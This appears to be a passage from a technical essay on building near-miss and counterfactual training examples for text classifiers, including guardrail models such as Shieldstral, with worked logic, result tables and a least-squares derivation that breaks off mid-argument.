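For the GPS rule, *P* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*c*₄ and the difference with respect to *c*₄ is *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃, so whether the person is an employee decides the label only when the other three conditions hold. In that case, the conversation is a breach if *c*₄ = 1 and a near miss if *c*₄ = 0, which matches Winston's idea.

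The formula is more useful when the definition contains an "or". Let *e* mean that the information concerns an employee, *g* that it is a GPS position and *h* that it is a home address, so that *P* = *e* ∧ (*g* ∨ *h*). Then:

- *e* decides the label when *g* ∨ *h* holds;
- *g* decides it when *e* ∧ ¬*h* holds;
- *h* decides it when *e* ∧ ¬*g* holds.

Four conversations are enough to show the effect of all three conditions:

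| What the assistant gives | *e* | *g* | *h* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's coordinates | 1 | 1 | 0 | breach |
| An employee's home address | 1 | 0 | 1 | breach |
| An employee's shift times | 1 | 0 | 0 | no breach |
| A neighbour's coordinates | 0 | 1 | 0 | no breach |

Comparing the employee's coordinates with the neighbour's isolates *e*. Comparing the employee's coordinates with the shift times isolates *g*, and comparing the home address with the shift times isolates *h*.

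The aviation guidance DO-178B requires this kind of coverage for the most critical airborne software, under the name modified condition/decision coverage. According to NASA, it generally takes at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* inputs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. In an exercise from the tutorial, testing all the combinations of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while 37 tests would take less than a second. A survey of five airborne systems found two expressions with 36 or more conditions.

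For a conjunction of four conditions, *n* + 1 is five, one fewer than the six examples that teach the GPS rule. The extra example is the second positive, which shows a learner that the remaining features are irrelevant. A tester who only checks whether each listed condition has an effect doesn't need it. But a programmer can also add a condition that doesn't belong, and some testing strategies vary the irrelevant inputs to catch this.

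Sun, Zai and Liu (2015), in *Evaluating and comparing fault-based testing strategies for general Boolean specifications*, compared 18 strategies. They generated 1,000 random expressions and made 4,002 faulty versions, each with one mistake, such as a missing condition, an extra condition or "and" in place of "or". A strategy detected a fault if at least one of its tests gave different answers for the correct and faulty versions. Four of the strategies correspond closely to kinds of training data:

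| Tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Positives that vary the irrelevant inputs | 69.2% |
| Near misses that vary the irrelevant inputs | 68.4% |
| Pairs of a positive and a near miss that differ in one condition | 84.9% |
| All of the above together | 99.3–99.4% |

The positives alone detected only 31.6% of the faults in which a condition was missing. The most thorough strategy, which used every near miss and nearly every kind of positive, detected 99.8%, but it found less than a quarter as many faults per test as the combination in the last row.

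These results support using near misses and varied positives together, though they concern random expressions with one artificial mistake each. A classifier's mistakes can be much stranger than a missing "and". The experiment also measures only how many wrong rules a set of examples can expose, and detecting a mistake is easier than training a classifier not to make it.

Kuhn's analysis also covers a fault that resembles a shortcut, in which the program tests the wrong variable. Suppose a classifier checks whether the reply contains a person's name, *s*, when it should check whether the person is an employee. For the GPS rule, the two versions disagree when

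(*c*₄ ⊕ *s*) ∧ *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ = 1,

so the other three conditions must hold, and exactly one of *c*₄ and *s* must be true. A message with "your father's" coordinates cannot expose the shortcut, because it contains neither an employee nor a name. Ken Obi the neighbour can, because he has a name but is not an employee. The driver's staff number exposes it from the other side. Near misses are therefore more informative when the writer also considers which feature might stand in for the broken condition, and keeps that feature in place.

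Kuhn proves that any test that exposes a replaced condition also exposes the same condition with its value reversed. This helps explain why the tests used by Weyuker and colleagues detected every wrongly negated expression but missed some replaced conditions. Kuhn also cites a study of bug reports on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, in which about half the faults were omissions. Programmers often seem to forget a condition, and a classifier that flags everybody's coordinates is in effect missing one too.

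### Near misses from logic rules

Boolean expressions treat "is an employee" as a single true-or-false value, but many definitions describe relations between several people or things. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) presents GENME, a program that takes a relational rule learned by another program and explains it to a person by generating near misses. Under one such rule, A is B's grandfather if A is male, A is a parent of some C, and C is a parent of B.

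Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and a parent of Tom, who is Kate's parent. GENME replaces "male" with its opposite, "female", and searches the family tree for people who fit the altered rule but not the original. It finds Jodie, who is also Tom's parent and so Kate's grandmother. The program ranks near misses by *degree*, the number of people it had to swap. Jodie has degree 1 because the program swapped only Ian.

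Rabold and colleagues recommend using opposites because a bare "not" is too vague for many subjects. A shape that is not large, for example, may be small or medium. The user supplies the pairs of opposites and decides which conditions have to change together. For "parent" and "child", GENME replaces both occurrences at once, which turns a grandfather into a grandson. Changing only the first would also have produced a near miss, because a male child of someone's parent is that person's brother, not their grandfather. The near misses therefore depend on what the user treats as a single change.

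Ranking matters because breaking a condition does not guarantee a close example. Of 96 pairs in the family tree that are not grandfather and grandchild, GENME counted eight as near misses, and only one pair, Jodie and Kate, had degree 1. In another test, the concept was a file that a user could safely delete. For one such file, 68 of the 80 files outside the concept counted as near misses, but again only one had degree 1. GENME can only choose among existing people and files, whereas a language model can invent new ones.

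Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people to rate explanations of "grandfather" from 1 to 5. For understanding what the concept excludes, near misses scored 4.30, more distant negatives 3.67, and the rule itself 2.95. For understanding the general concept, the rule scored 4.97 and near misses only 2.93, which makes sense because an example of someone who isn't a grandfather would leave a newcomer unsure what the word means. The ratings measure how helpful people found the explanations, not whether people classified new cases better after seeing them.

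Some conditions cannot fail on their own. Suppose a writer splits the GPS rule into two conditions, "the position belongs to a person" and "the person is an employee". No conversation can break the first without breaking the second, since every employee is a person. The writer can drop the first condition, because the shorter rule gives the same answer every time.

Other conditions depend on each other only because of how the writer words them. If the assistant discloses nothing, it makes no sense to ask whether what it disclosed was a GPS position. The first row of the worked table avoids this by putting the coordinates in the customer's message, so the conversation still contains a driver's position. Repetition causes a similar problem. In "an employee's coordinates or an employee's home address", the word "employee" appears twice, and a writer who treats the two occurrences as separate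 conditions will try to change one without the other. Rewriting the rule as "an employee's coordinates or home address" prevents this.

### Automatic rewriting of definitions and examples

A program can also rewrite the definition itself. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) did this in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* to train sentence encoders. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The training data contained 3.3 million pairs from the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary, each pairing two synonyms or a term with its definition. They made the negatives by applying five rules to the correct definitions.

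To isolate the effect of these negatives, they compared an encoder trained with them to an otherwise identical one trained without them. Each score below is the probability that the encoder rates a correct definition as closer to its term than an altered one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Rule | What it does | Kind of negative | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "a sustained increase in prices" becomes "a sustained decrease in prices" | near miss | 0.946 | 0.964 |
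| Negation | "is a warm-blooded vertebrate" becomes "is not a warm-blooded vertebrate" | close in wording only | 0.528 | 0.984 |
| Same part of speech | substitutes the definition of a random noun for a noun's, and so on | random | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Same prefix | substitutes the definition of a word with the same prefix, such as *un-* | mostly random | 0.919 | 0.928 |
| Different type | "the capital city of France" becomes "a multinational technology corporation" | distant | 0.472 | 0.976 |

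Only the antonym rule consistently targets near misses, because it reverses one part of the definition and keeps the rest. Its labels can still be doubtful. One training definition describes tea as a hot drink, and changing "hot" to "cold" gives a fair description of iced tea. Negation changes a single word, but "not a warm-blooded vertebrate" applies to bricks as well as lizards. The other three rules replace the whole definition. One of them matches words by prefix, which may occasionally pair related words but doesn't ensure it.

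The near misses produced a small gain, from 0.946 to 0.964, though there was little room for a larger one. The big gains came from negation and changes of type. Mohr and colleagues used the same five rules for training and testing, so the encoder may have learned to penalise an inserted "not" without understanding negation any better. The low score of 0.472 for changes of type is puzzling, since a definition of the wrong type should be at least as easy to reject as a random one. The negatives made no real difference when the encoder had to search for the right definition, which it ranked in its top ten 65.7% of the time without them and 65.1% with them. Each encoder had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

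Language models can make changes that would be hard to write as fixed rules. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a system that turns business questions into database queries for the car maker Li Auto. The company's definitions of its sales figures include mandatory constraints. For example, a question about "Net New Leads" must specify the car series. The training pipeline generates questions that omit one of these constraints, and the correct response is for the system to ask for the missing information.

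The same pipeline also produces undecided cases on purpose. It makes a precise question vague by replacing "Inner Mongolia" with "northern province", or a date with "recently". The target response is then to ask what the user meant. It can also keep the question unchanged and delete part of the database description, so that the system should refuse to answer.

Tian and colleagues carefully checked the original questions before altering them. The language model wrote each database query three times, and they kept the question only if all three versions matched. They then ran the query and had people inspect a sample. These checks give the altered questions a sound starting point, but they cannot show that an alteration removed only the intended constraint. The trained system's 91.48% accuracy on a benchmark made with the same method cannot show this either, because it measures the system's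 answers, not the quality of the alterations.

One could measure how often a generator breaks only the intended condition by having a judge assess each condition separately, then counting the outputs in which the intended condition fails and all the others hold. The rate could fall quickly as definitions get longer. If a generator handles each condition correctly 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it would get all four conditions of the GPS rule right in 81% of its outputs (0.95⁴), and all the conditions of a ten-condition definition right in 60%.

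A generator does more harm when it fails to break the intended condition than when it breaks an extra one. In the first case, the example is a positive with a negative label, which teaches the classifier to reject valid examples. In the second, the example is still a correct negative, though a less informative one. If resources for checking are limited, checks should therefore start with the condition the generator was supposed to break.

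Some classifiers take the rule as input along with the conversation, so one can change the rule instead of the content. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail model for text and images, uses this method to stop the model from associating certain content with a fixed label. The pipeline keeps the content, edits the active rules and works out the label again. It also generates new rules to suit the content. A final check confirms that the new label agrees with the edited policy and that any example labelled unsafe matches an active rule.

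With the GPS rule, one could change "employees" to "people" and leave the conversation about Ken Obi the neighbour as it is. The label would change from no breach to breach, and only the rule edit could explain the change. This works because the conversation is a near miss that fails only the employee condition. The same edit would not change the label of the conversation about the broken vase, which fails the other conditions too. Rule edits therefore still depend on having examples close to the boundary, and they do not help with a classifier that is not given the rule.

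### Concepts without a fixed list of conditions

All these methods assume that someone can list a concept's conditions. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Philosophers call such concepts *family-resemblance concepts*, and company policies use many of them.

Suppose the parcel company forbids "pushy selling" and lists five signs of it in its guidelines: inventing a deadline, repeating an offer after a refusal, hiding the price, flattering the customer and warning of regret. In a simple model, a reply is pushy if it shows at least three of these signs. No single sign is necessary or sufficient. Adding or removing a sign changes the label only when exactly two of the other four are present, which is true of 6 of the 16 possible combinations of those four.

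If a reply counts as pushy when it has at least three of five signs, removing one sign from a typical positive doesn't produce a near miss. A reply with all five signs is still pushy after the writer removes any one or two of them, so a procedure that automatically labels the result as a negative will be wrong. The writer has to start from replies with exactly three signs. There are ten such combinations, and removing each sign in turn from each combination gives 30 contrastive pairs.

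Real guidelines rarely specify how many signs of pushiness are enough. They are more likely to just list signs, and an invented deadline may count for more than two bits of flattery. Removing a sign therefore often leaves an undecided case. It can be easier to ask what else the reply could be. For example, a reply that urges a customer to act today might be an honest reminder that an offer ends at midnight. People may agree on that label more readily than on whether two signs of pushiness are too few.

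## Near misses taken from neighbouring concepts

Honest reminders, such as the one about the offer that ends at midnight, are a separate concept from pushy selling, so a language model can produce near misses for pushy selling by writing honest reminders. The same method works for concepts with clear conditions, as an alternative to breaking the conditions one at a time.

For a target concept *A* and a neighbouring concept *B*, the useful negatives are the examples in *B* but not in *A*, written *B* \ *A*. Any example of *B* works if the two concepts cannot overlap, but otherwise the generator must also avoid *A*. For example, disclosing an employee's home address is a neighbour of disclosing an employee's GPS position. A reply that discloses both belongs to both concepts, so it still breaks a rule against disclosing GPS positions.

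### Where neighbours come from

The table shows four ways of finding a neighbour, applied to the GPS rule.

| Source | Neighbour | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| A sibling category | Disclosing an employee's home address | "Marta Ruiz lives at 14 Mill Lane" |
| Another sense of a word | "Coordinates" as a verb | "Marta Ruiz coordinates our London drivers" |
| A permitted counterpart | Directing customers to the company's premises | "Our depot is at 51.5072, −0.1276" |
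| Another attribute of the same thing | Saying when an employee will arrive | "Marta Ruiz will be with you at 3pm" |

A *sibling category* shares the target's parent in a taxonomy, or tree of categories. Here the parent might be "disclosing personal information about staff". Disclosing the address would surely break another company rule, but it is a negative example for this one.

*Conversational Image Segmentation* (Sahoo and Gkioxari, 2026) trains a model to take a photograph and a request, such as to find the surfaces that could safely hold something hot, and mark the matching pixels. To discourage the model from marking something whatever the request, Sahoo and Gkioxari had a language model that can read images write requests with no correct match. Some of these name an object that would suit the scene but is absent, such as a wine glass at a dinner table without one. Others give an object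 in the photograph the wrong attribute, such as asking for a wooden chair when the chair is metal. A model then checked that nothing in the photograph fitted the request. The training set has 106,000 positive conversational pairs and an equal number of negatives, for which the right answer is to mark nothing. The ablations in the main text, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, vary the order of training and the model's architecture but not the negatives, so they cannot show how much the negatives helped.

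### One text with two questions

The largest use of sibling categories is in Shieldstral, a guardrail model with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a classifier that receives an instruction, a yes/no question and a document to judge. If *z*yes and *z*no are the model's raw scores for the two answers, its safety score is

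*s* = exp(*z*yes) / (exp(*z*yes) + exp(*z*no)),

and it answers yes when *s* is above 0.5. A company can ask about its own policy by writing its own question. The model therefore has to cope with categories that were not in its training data, and the researchers wanted to teach it to tell similar categories apart in general.

They started with a taxonomy of 11 broad classes and 73 *leaf categories*, the narrowest ones, which they derived from the taxonomies of existing public datasets. They then generated examples as follows:

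1. Take a harmless text, a target category and one of the target's siblings.
2. In a single call, have a language model rewrite the text so that it shows the target and avoids the sibling. The same call produces one question about the target and one about the sibling.
3. Pair the rewritten text with the target question, with the answer "yes".
4. Pair the same text with the sibling question, with the answer "no".
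5. Pair the text with a question about each broader category above the target, with the answer "yes".

In one Shieldstral example, the rewritten text encourages somebody to set fire to a place while people are asleep there. The text is a positive example for a question about violence and a negative example for a question about the sibling concept. This rewriting procedure produced about 4.4 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training samples.

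As with the edited rules in SingGuard, one text can have both labels because the label also depends on the question. If a model ignores the question, it has to give both copies of the text the same probability *p* of "yes". Its loss on the pair, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log *p* − log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 1/2. Ignoring the question therefore does no better than tossing a coin.

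Step 5 upsets this balance. A leaf with two levels above it contributes three samples with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". On those four samples, a model that ignored the question would do best with *p* = 3/4, which is above the threshold for answering yes.

Calvi and colleagues also built contrasts from 45.2 million samples in public datasets, without rewriting the samples. They paired harmful texts with questions about categories that the texts did not belong to, and attacks on one group of people with questions about another group. Because any absent category can supply a negative, they balanced the numbers by repeating the positives with reworded questions. For images, which are harder to rewrite, they had a language model write around 2,000 questions covering 14 categories. About 30% of these were phrased in reverse, such as whether an image is safe from violence. They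 also paired images with questions about sibling categories.

### What the generated data changed

To test the model on unfamiliar categories, Calvi and colleagues designed a second taxonomy from scratch, with 12 broad classes, 26 subcategories and 52 leaves. Ten of the 12 classes have a rough counterpart in the training taxonomy, but the leaves differ in name and scope. For instance, the training taxonomy has two leaves for privacy, while the test taxonomy has four.

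The test examples pair two texts with one question, reversing the training arrangement. In one case, a language model started from a harmless question about whether people can control gravity with their minds and wrote two versions, one describing physical harm and the other a kidnapping. Both were paired with a question about deliberate physical harm. A second language model checked the labels. The final test set came from different language models than the training data. A separate validation set, which the researchers used to compare versions of Shieldstral, came from the same models as the training data.

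The table gives the validation results and scores on Aegis v2, a publicly available safety benchmark. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that get a "yes".

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on Aegis v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
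| Merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

The generated data raised F1 by 23.3 points on the new taxonomy and lowered it by 1.4 points on Aegis v2. The 23.3-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because labelling every example positive would already give a high F1. Before any safety training, the model labelled every validation example negative and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the examples are positive. Labelling them all positive would give 62% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 77. The public-data version scored well below that because it labelled too few examples positive.

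The same figures show how often the model wrongly accepted sibling texts. Out of 100 validation examples, about 62 are positives and 38 are negatives. With the generated data, the model found 59 of the positives. Its precision was 75.9%, so it must have accepted about 78 examples in total, including 19 negatives. That is half of the negatives, compared with about 8% for the public-data version.

This result is odd because the data was meant to teach the difference between siblings, and its negatives are sibling texts. Until the merging step, the model had mostly learned to answer yes more often. The surplus of positives from step 5 may be one cause, but the researchers do not report a version without it.

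Merging repaired most of the damage. The researchers took three *checkpoints*, which are saved sets of a model's weights: the version trained on public and generated data, the version trained on public data, and the ordinary instruction-following model from the same family. They combined these in proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two at a time, by spherical linear interpolation. For weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ at an angle θ to each other, this method moves a fraction *t* of the way along the arc between them:

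*w* = [sin((1 − *t*)θ) / sin θ] *w*₁ + [sin(*t*θ) / sin θ] *w*₂

The merged model recovered 0.9 of the 1.4 points lost on Aegis v2. On the new taxonomy it accepted only about 12% of the negatives and still found 86% of the positives. Adding the instruction-following model alone left precision at 75.9%, so the improvement in precision came from mixing the public-data version back in.

The merged model is better evidence for the generated data than the version before merging, because it finds nearly twice as many positives as the public-data version at slightly higher precision. But all these figures use a threshold of 0.5. The ablation doesn't include a lower threshold for the public-data version, which would also have raised its recall, or a higher one for the version with generated data, which would probably have raised its precision.

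It also cannot show that the sibling contrasts caused the gain, because the 4.4 million samples added new categories, new phrasings and a large amount of text written by language models. Calvi and colleagues did not test an equal amount of generated data without the contrasts, such as rewritten texts with only target questions, and harmless texts as the negatives. The public-data version cannot serve as a baseline without contrasts, since it was already trained on harmful texts paired with questions about absent categories.

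The training and validation texts also come from the same language models, so a model trained on rewritten texts may do well on the validation set partly because it has learned their style. Calvi and colleagues argue that the gain must be real generalisation because the two taxonomies differ, but a new set of categories does not change the style of the text. The final model's score of 91.3 on the test set from other language models is reassuring, but they do not report the public-data version's score there. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons through a written policy before answering, scored 94.1 on the same test, but it is much slower because it writes out its reasoning.

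The test negatives may also be easier than near misses should be. The prompt for the negative version prohibited any terms related to the target category. A kidnapping described without mentioning injury is easy to distinguish from an assault. A harder test would include text that mentions injuries but isn't about deliberate harm, such as an account of a skiing accident.

### Shared words and irrelevant negatives

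Neighbours based on word senses, by contrast, keep the target's vocabulary but change its meaning. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts inside language models, built hard negatives from words with several senses. A writer can do the same by listing words typical of the target, finding their other meanings, and asking for text that uses one of those meanings. In DynaBench, the seashells from Cayman Shells Ltd. are a negative of this type for the rule about shell companies. They reveal whether a classifier reacts to "shell" and "Cayman" regardless of meaning. Such negatives are easy for a model that already distinguishes the meanings, and they don't test cases where the vocabulary has its usual sense, such as the coordinates of somebody's father.

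Abdelwahab and colleagues generated sentence pairs for concepts such as ambition and envy. For the negatives, they prompted for text irrelevant to the concept, "not even showing the opposite". The two sentences in a pair follow the same template but usually differ widely in meaning. The researchers also discarded pairs that named the concept or a close synonym, which removes the most obvious shortcut.

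There is a reasonable case for including irrelevant negatives. The data trains *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers to detect whether a concept is present. If every negative for ambition described a lazy person, a probe might learn the difference between lazy and ambitious people and give arbitrary answers about a recipe. Most text a monitor processes will have nothing to do with ambition, so the probe needs to handle it correctly.

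The drawback is that, in sentences this short, a probe can get most of its accuracy from topic words alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues gave the probe only an average of the words' initial vectors, which the model has not yet adjusted for context, and it still reached 87% accuracy for ambition on Llama-3-8B. A probe that read the last word's contextual vector at the model's final layer reached 92%. The test sentences came from the same generator, so they can't show whether the envy probe would also respond to admiration, or to resentment of somebody who has no advantage. Few of the generated negatives describe such neighbouring concepts, and those that do are there by accident. In one, the narrator admires a woman's profile picture and leaves a heartfelt comment.

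### Permitted neighbours in a written constitution

For a prohibited category, the most important neighbours are often things that people are allowed to do. Sharma and colleagues put these into the definition itself when they generated training data for Anthropic's classifiers. The permitted half of their list of rules, which they call a constitution, has topics of three kinds:

- harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of fireworks, cooking or batteries;
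- harmful requests outside chemistry, such as making counterfeit money;
- harmless requests outside chemistry, such as gardening advice.

The middle group is on the list of permitted topics because the classifier only needs to detect chemical weapons, and other safeguards can deal with forgery. These examples stop the classifier from treating everything harmful as a positive.

Some entries on the permitted list are much closer to the prohibited list. The prohibited list covers concentrating chemical agents and developing release systems for weapons, while the permitted list includes "Increasing concentration when working" and release systems for a computer program. These pairs use the same words in different senses. Getting round export controls on animals differs from the prohibited version mainly in what crosses the border, so it resembles a near miss that fails one condition.

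The generator writes both a harmful and a harmless answer to each query, so the answer classifier is trained on permitted replies to dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues then used a language model to filter out accidental refusals. This probably helps the contrast between harmful and harmless answers as well as the quality of the data. If most of the harmless answers were refusals, a classifier could learn to recognise the wording of a refusal and still flag a useful, permitted answer.

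The list can also grow in response to errors. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found which harmless topics an earlier classifier tended to block, added them to the constitution and retrained, which reduced false alarms. For one version, however, they left out data from automated attacks on the model because the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the prohibited categories and made the training data noisier.

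### Parts of the boundary without a named neighbour

Examples from a neighbouring concept mark only one side of the target concept's boundary. Suppose the parcel company teaches a classifier the GPS rule using examples from sibling categories in its staff-privacy policy. A reply that gives an employee's home address breaks only the condition that the information is a GPS position, so it reduces the number of candidate rules that fit the typical examples from 15 to 8. Replies with phone numbers, salaries and shift times break the same condition and eliminate no more rules. One of the 8 remaining rules flags every GPS position, whoever or whatever it belongs to, so the classifier could still flag the position of the customer's father however many sibling examples it trained on.

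The father is missing because nobody would list him as a sibling concept in a taxonomy of staff privacy. Shieldstral's generated pairs have a similar gap. The rewritten text is always harmful, so the "no" answers teach the model to tell one harm from another, but not to tell violence from boxing, surgery or crime fiction. The harmless negatives have to come from the public data, which may not include such cases.

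When near misses come from pairs of sibling categories, the layout of the taxonomy also determines which concepts get compared. The Shieldstral test taxonomy puts identity theft next to trade secrets, under privacy, and "identity deception" next to counterfeiting, under property crime. The two identity categories are surely easier to confuse with each other than with their siblings, but they are never compared because they have different parents.

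Siblings can also overlap too much. The test taxonomy treats doxxing, publishing somebody's private details to expose them, as a sibling of disclosing personal information. Calvi and colleagues intended siblings not to overlap, but it is hard to see how a text could doxx somebody without disclosing personal information. For this pair, *B* \ *A* is close to empty, and a generator asked to fill it will produce either a weak example of doxxing or a wrong label. The training taxonomy has more room for this problem because it combines categories from several sources and has both a "Sexual Content" and a "Sexual Explicit" category. The researchers describe using a second model to check the labels of the test texts, but they describe no such check for the rewritten training texts.

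Breaking the rule's conditions one at a time would have produced the father's case even if nobody had thought of fathers, because the rule includes the employee condition. A concept like pushy selling has no list of conditions to break, so its missing neighbours have to come from the classifier's mistakes, as in the feedback loop that Sharma and colleagues describe. People name a neighbouring concept only after the classifier has wrongly blocked examples of it often enough for somebody to notice.

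## Counterfactual edits and their record on new data

A writer can also produce a near miss without a list of conditions or a named neighbour, by changing an existing example just enough to reverse its correct label. Both versions then go into the training data. The worked pairs for the GPS rule are counterfactual edits of this kind, since each near miss changes one condition of a written breach. But most research on the method has started from real texts, such as film reviews, and let the editor decide what to change.

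### Why edited pairs should remove shortcuts

Suppose a training set contains 100 film reviews with the word "horror", and 80 of them are negative. A classifier can use the word as a shortcut for labeling a review negative. An editor then reverses the opinion in each of the 100 reviews but keeps the word, which adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. The combined set has 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts the label.

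The same holds for every feature that no edit changes, including features that nobody has noticed. Each pair contributes one positive and one negative with the same value *v* of the feature, so

P(positive | feature = *v*) = 1/2

for every value. Whatever stays the same within a pair cannot explain why the labels differ. For this to give a better classifier, four things have to be true:

1. The edit reverses the correct label.
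2. The edit changes only what decides the label. If editors reverse most sentences by inserting "not", the word "not" becomes a new shortcut.
3. Taken together, the edits change every feature that decides the label. A deciding feature that no edit touches also ends up with a probability of 1/2, so it looks like a shortcut.
4. The learner drops a feature that no longer predicts the label. A learner that can recognise edited texts might still use "horror" in the originals.

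### Film reviews and sentence pairs

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced the standard datasets of counterfactual edits. The researchers paid crowd workers to reverse the opinion in about 2,400 film reviews, with instructions to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Workers changed a rating from three stars out of ten to eight, put scare quotes around praise, or wrote that a setting was "supposed to be fantastic". The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

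They then trained classifiers on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited, and tested them on text from other sources. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, and of an LSTM, an older kind of network without pretraining.

| Test data | LSTM, originals only | LSTM, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
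| Amazon reviews | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Edits improved 14 of the 15 results across five kinds of classifier. On ordinary film reviews, BERT scored slightly lower with the edits (88.5%) than without them (90.2%). BERT also gained much less from the edits than the LSTM did, perhaps because pretraining had already reduced its reliance on some of the shortcuts.

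The weights of simple linear classifiers are direct evidence that the edits removed shortcuts. Classifiers trained only on the originals used "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Those trained on both versions gave these words little weight. But BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so a large network may be able to keep a shortcut for texts it classifies as originals.

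Kaushik and colleagues also edited data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors". Workers took pairs from SNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset, and wrote four edited versions of each. They changed only the premise to produce each of the two other labels, and did the same with the hypothesis. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

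An equal-size comparison shows what BERT gained and lost:

| Training data | Accuracy on original tests | Accuracy on edited tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 pairs, original and edited | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 64.3 |

Training on the edits raised accuracy on edited tests by 11.7 points and lowered it on original tests by 4.3. On the edited tests, a classifier trained on 8,300 pairs with edits beat one trained on 500,000 without. However, the same pool of workers produced the edited tests and the edited training data under the same instructions, so the gain shows that the classifier learned to handle such edits but doesn't establish that it handles new data.

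The inference edits weakened one well-known shortcut, which is predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.7% of the time. But an LSTM trained on only the hypotheses from 8,300 original pairs scored 60.2%, because crowd workers tend to write contradictions and entailments in recognisable ways. With edits in the training set, it scored 44.0%. When a worker edits the premise, the same hypothesis appears with three different labels, so its wording is less useful for predicting the label.

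### Results on new inference data

A year later, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared models trained on the edited dataset with models trained on unedited datasets of similar size. The edits did not improve generalisation to new inference data, and they sometimes made models less robust to examples designed to be difficult. Huang and colleagues concluded that standard crowdsourcing does not appear to be an effective way to collect edited data.

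In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) repeated the comparison with two pretrained models. They trained on SNLI, whose sentences describe photographs, and tested on MNLI, an inference dataset with a much wider range of text. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

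The effect of edits also depended on the amount of data. On MNLI, edits helped when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, the models trained on edited data stopped improving, while those trained on unedited data kept improving and overtook them. For yes/no questions about a passage, edits made no difference at about 1,000 examples, and adding more edits made results on new data worse.

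Comparing datasets of equal size is fair only if an edit costs as much as a new example. If edits are cheaper, the same budget buys more of them. According to Joshi and He, *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020), a study of edited data for question answering, found edits useful only when they were much cheaper to create than ordinary examples. Joshi and He also cite a finding by Bowman and colleagues that the two cost about the same. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revision, which took workers four or five minutes. Language models have since made both edits and new examples cheap to write, so the cost of checking labels now matters more.

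### When edits change only some of the deciding features

Joshi and He blame the disappointing results on edits that cover too few of the relevant features. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two children" to "three children". If all the edits change verbs, a classifier can learn to compare only the verbs and ignore the numbers.

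They make the argument exact with a simple model. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has deciding features *x*ᵣ, whose relation to the label never changes, and shortcut features *x*ₛ, whose relation may differ in new data:

*x*ᵣ = *y*μᵣ + noise

*x*ₛ = *y*μₛ + noise

The vectors μᵣ and μₛ set how strongly each group of features follows the label. To keep the algebra short, let both have length 1 and let the noise in every feature have variance 1. The learner fits a linear score *w*ᵀ*x* to the label by least squares. With unlimited unedited data, it arrives at

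*w* = (μᵣ/3, μₛ/3),

which relies on the shortcut as much as on the deciding features. A learner that ignored the shortcut would arrive at (μᵣ/2, 0).

A complete edit moves all the deciding features to where they would be for the opposite label, by adding −2*y*μᵣ, and leaves the shortcut features alone. Training on originals and complete edits together gives the right rule for the following reasons:

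1. The shortcut features average *y*μₛ in an original. They have the same average in its edited version, where the label is now −*y*. Over the whole set, they have no correlation with the label.
2. The deciding features move with the label, so their correlation with it stays as it was.
3. The products of deciding and shortcut features are positive on average in one half of the data and equally negative in the other, or the reverse. They cancel, so the shortcut cannot regain weight through its correlation with the deciding features.
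4. Least squares therefore gives the shortcut a weight of zero and arrives at (μᵣ/2, 0).

If every edit changes only some of the deciding features, the others stay fixed while the label reverses, just as the shortcut features do. Least squares gives these unedited features zero weight too, so the learner loses part of the deciding signal along with the shortcut. We write μ₁ for the part of μᵣ that belongs to the edited features, and *a* = ‖μ₁‖² for their share of the deciding signal.

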